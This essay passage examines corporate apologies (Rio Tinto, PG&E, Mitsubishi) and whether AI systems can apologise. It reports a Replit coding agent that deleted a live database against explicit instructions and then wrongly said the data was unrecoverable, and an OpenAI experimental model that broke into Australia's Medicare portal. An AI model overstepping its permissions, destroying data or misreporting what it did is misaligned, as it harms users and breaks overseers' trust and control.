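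The senior executive, Hikaru Kimura, told Murphy that he felt "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". He seems to have been describing his own feelings. Mitsubishi could authorise him to say this, and Murphy could reasonably take it as the company's answer, but that doesn't mean the company itself felt pain.

The terms of the meeting also make it harder to say how much the feeling mattered. Mitsubishi agreed to apologise only if it could be sure beforehand that someone would accept, so Murphy's acceptance was more or less decided before he saw anyone bow. His remark about the feeling is better evidence for LeBar, but it comes from one man and concerns what a victim values in an apology, which doesn't settle what a wrongdoer needs in order to deserve blame.

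### Rio Tinto and Juukan Gorge

In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto, with legal permission, blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to reach iron ore. People had used one of the shelters for about 46,000 years, and the site was sacred to its traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) people. The company later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had considered four plans for the pit, three of which would have spared the shelters. It had shown the PKKP only the fourth, which gave it access to ore worth about A$135 million.

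Rio Tinto first apologised publicly for the distress it had caused. In a leaked recording of a staff meeting, the head of its iron ore business explained that the company had not apologised for the event itself. Smith's standard rules out apologising for distress instead of the event that caused it. Someone can be sorry that people are upset while thinking he did nothing wrong, so the first apology did not amount even to functional guilt.

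The company's position changed under pressure. In August its board cut the bonuses of three executives, including the chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques. Investors and Aboriginal groups called this inadequate, and in September the company announced that all three would leave. Jacques lost about £2.7 million in bonuses, but his total pay for the year still rose because of earlier share awards. The company also admitted that destroying the shelters had been wrong. In 2022 it agreed to fund a foundation for the PKKP with an undisclosed sum, and in 2025 the two sides signed an agreement that involves the PKKP in planning the mines on their land.

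Pressure from investors can't easily explain all of this, because the company signed an agreement five years later, when most of the newspapers had lost interest. Björnsson and Hess would ask whether the company would now respond the same way, without the outcry, if it learned that it had damaged another site. The best evidence would be how it treats other sites, both elsewhere and on PKKP land, where the 2025 agreement gives the PKKP a part in the planning.

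### PG&E's guilty pleas

In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission tower belonging to the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The line it had been holding started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. As the judge read out the names of the dead, the chief executive, Bill Johnson, looked at each victim's photograph and answered "guilty".

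It is hard to think of a fuller admission, since it named the victims, was made in front of their families, and concerned the deaths themselves. Johnson had joined the company about six months after the fire, so he was confessing to something he had no part in. Some relatives may still have wanted someone to stand there, and if so, LeBar's point about Murphy applies to them too.

The fine and costs came to about $4 million, which was close to the legal maximum but trivial for a company of PG&E's size. As part of its bankruptcy, the company had separately agreed to provide $13.5 billion in cash and shares for the victims of this fire and several earlier ones. The victims' compensation depended partly on the share price, so some had reason to hope the company would prosper.

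PG&E was already on probation when it pleaded guilty to the Camp Fire deaths. A jury had convicted it of safety violations and obstruction after one of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. Three months after the Camp Fire pleas, a tree fell on a PG&E line and started a fire that killed four people. Another fire in 2021 burned nearly a million acres. When the probation ended in January 2022, the federal judge who had supervised it called the company a "continuing menace to California".

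The pleas may have been sincere despite the later fires, since PG&E had tens of thousands of miles of old power lines and no company could replace them in a summer. In July 2021, when the second fire had been burning for a week, it announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles of them. Observers could have learned little about PG&E's sincerity from the courtroom alone, because a sincere company and one that wanted to get out of bankruptcy quickly would both have sent Johnson to say "guilty" 84 times.

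### An AI agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted it had broken his instructions. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes part of the admission: "This was a catastrophic failure on my part."

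As written, this is a better apology than Rio Tinto's first one, because the agent accepted responsibility for the deletion itself and addressed the person it had harmed. But it wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data; he tried and found that he could. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model can write that whatever state it is in, and nobody measured this agent's emotion vectors.

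The agent confessed, but it repaired nothing and gave up nothing. Replit made the repair and the reforms. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, said that the deletion should never have been possible, and offered Lemkin a refund. The company then separated customers' test databases from their live ones and added a mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. If a similar agent now deletes fewer databases, it will be because Replit put them out of its reach, whether or not the agent ever recognised that it had done wrong.

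### Whether a chatbot can apologise

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot apologise in a morally serious sense. Their case has three main premises:

1. A serious apology expresses the speaker's own recognition of having done wrong, and commits the speaker to changing.
2. This takes beliefs about oneself, intentions, and the ability to plan and keep up a relationship over time.
3. Chatbots have none of these.

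They conclude that even an elaborate apology from a chatbot is at most a rote one.

Some philosophers doubt the third premise. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think that advanced chatbots probably have states that are at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues are less sure, but say that beliefs about the world would not be enough, because an apology is about the speaker. People who hear someone else say "I am angry" do not conclude that they themselves are angry. Likewise, learning to use "I" from people who were talking about themselves does not give a chatbot beliefs about itself.

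They also reject the suggestion that users could pretend a chatbot is sorry. A person can point out a star by saying that it is above Orion's belt, without believing that there is a hunter in the sky. The pretence is useful because it directs the listener to a real star. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's statement as if somebody had asserted it, then check whether it is true. But a user who pretends that a chatbot is sorry learns only about an imaginary chatbot.

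The most practical objection to chatbots' apologies is that they come too easily. Many chatbots say sorry whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is groundless, and many keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes it. A person who behaved this way would not be taking responsibility for anything.

Magnus and colleagues concede that an apology would be informative if a system apologised more strongly for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. They also accept that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors. The best reply starts from these concessions. Suppose Lemkin's agent had kept a log of its actions and checked it before answering him. Suppose it had then admitted to deleting the database but declined to apologise for a fault that another program caused, and from then on had asked before deleting anything, in his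 project and in others.

This agent tells its own acts apart from those of others, and its apology reliably indicates what happened and what it will do next, so the apology would no longer be like the bank's recorded message. Magnus and colleagues would answer that the agent still feels no remorse, and that it is unclear how the agent could share a commitment to a moral principle. The first point repeats the emotion requirement and needs the same defence as before. The second is a fair challenge, and better behaviour alone would not meet it, since they insist that improving after an apology need not show a change of heart.

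The reply describes an agent that somebody could build, but it doesn't apply to the agent that deleted Lemkin's database. That agent apologised at length but was wrong about what Lemkin most needed to know, which was whether his data could be recovered.

LeBar notes that a company can make up for its lack of remorse by appointing somebody to feel it, because its decision procedures are distinct from any one person's mind, whereas a psychopathic businessman cannot. An AI agent seems to be in the businessman's position. The company that made the agent can send a person to apologise, but that person will be speaking for the company rather than the agent.

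### OpenAI's apology to Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model's tasks included researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

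Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after it arrived, so the government caused some of the delay.

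The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. OpenAI apologised a few days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at the start of his evidence to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

At least three things had gone wrong, and OpenAI did not speak about them in the same way.

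| What went wrong | Who did it | What OpenAI said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the portal | The model | It was unintended and "should not have happened" | Tighter network restrictions |
| Testing a model with fewer safeguards where it could reach outside websites | OpenAI | The model was experimental and for internal use only | Real-time monitoring, with an alarm for improper internet use |
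| Telling Australia late, and through a public inbox | OpenAI | "We also should have handled our response better" | Immediate notice, even with partial information |

OpenAI's clearest admission of its own fault therefore concerned the notification. It said of the break-in that its models had accessed the websites without authorisation. OpenAI could say "should not have happened" and still think that nobody there was to blame. Kwon may have gone further at the hearing, though reports differ. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that the company should have handled its "response" better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives the word as "responsibilities", which could also cover the decision to run the test.

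Nobody asked the model to apologise. By Shoemaker's account this was sensible, since there is no sign that the model could have appreciated what it did from Australia's point of view. But it also means that the apology left open whether the model had done wrong or only malfunctioned. OpenAI accepted responsibility for its model roughly as an owner does for a dog that has bitten someone, where the owner can be at fault for leaving the gate open even if the dog is not to blame.

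Some of OpenAI's conduct supports its claim to be sorry. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about unintended actions by its agents, and says it is spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for more. It also promised Australia a local task force and help with cyber defence, partly through credits from an existing $1 billion fund. The best evidence of reform is that OpenAI reported another breach, of a New South Wales government site, within 48 hours, after taking about four weeks to report the Medicare breach.

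Other evidence suggests the opposite. Kwon said OpenAI had taken four weeks because it wanted to understand the facts first. But its email to Services Australia reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and less than three weeks later the company stated that the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the delay had not produced an accurate account.

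This was also OpenAI's second apology that year for failing to alert someone. In April, Altman wrote to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not warned the authorities about the suspect in a mass shooting there (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI had drawn a general lesson from that failure, it would probably not have taken four weeks to report the breach to its victim, although reporting a user to the police is a different decision and different staff may have made it. The 48-hour report is more encouraging, but OpenAI made it when the Australian government and press were watching closely.

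The apology had few legal consequences for OpenAI. In late September, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the government would bring criminal charges if it could, but had not worked out who was legally responsible. By November the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the breach broke no existing law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

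On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, whose findings remain unpublished. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, he plans legislation, due in 2027, to make AI companies report such breaches and to set up a regulator that can penalise them. Companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties, much as American courts give sentencing credit for self-reporting. That protection will make later disclosures more common and less informative about the companies making them.

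The review also asked officials to consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious harm by AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such an offence would attribute the wrong to the company that ran the model, as in the second row of the table, and a court would not need to decide whether the model itself could do wrong. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to plead that they "did not know the computer was loaded".
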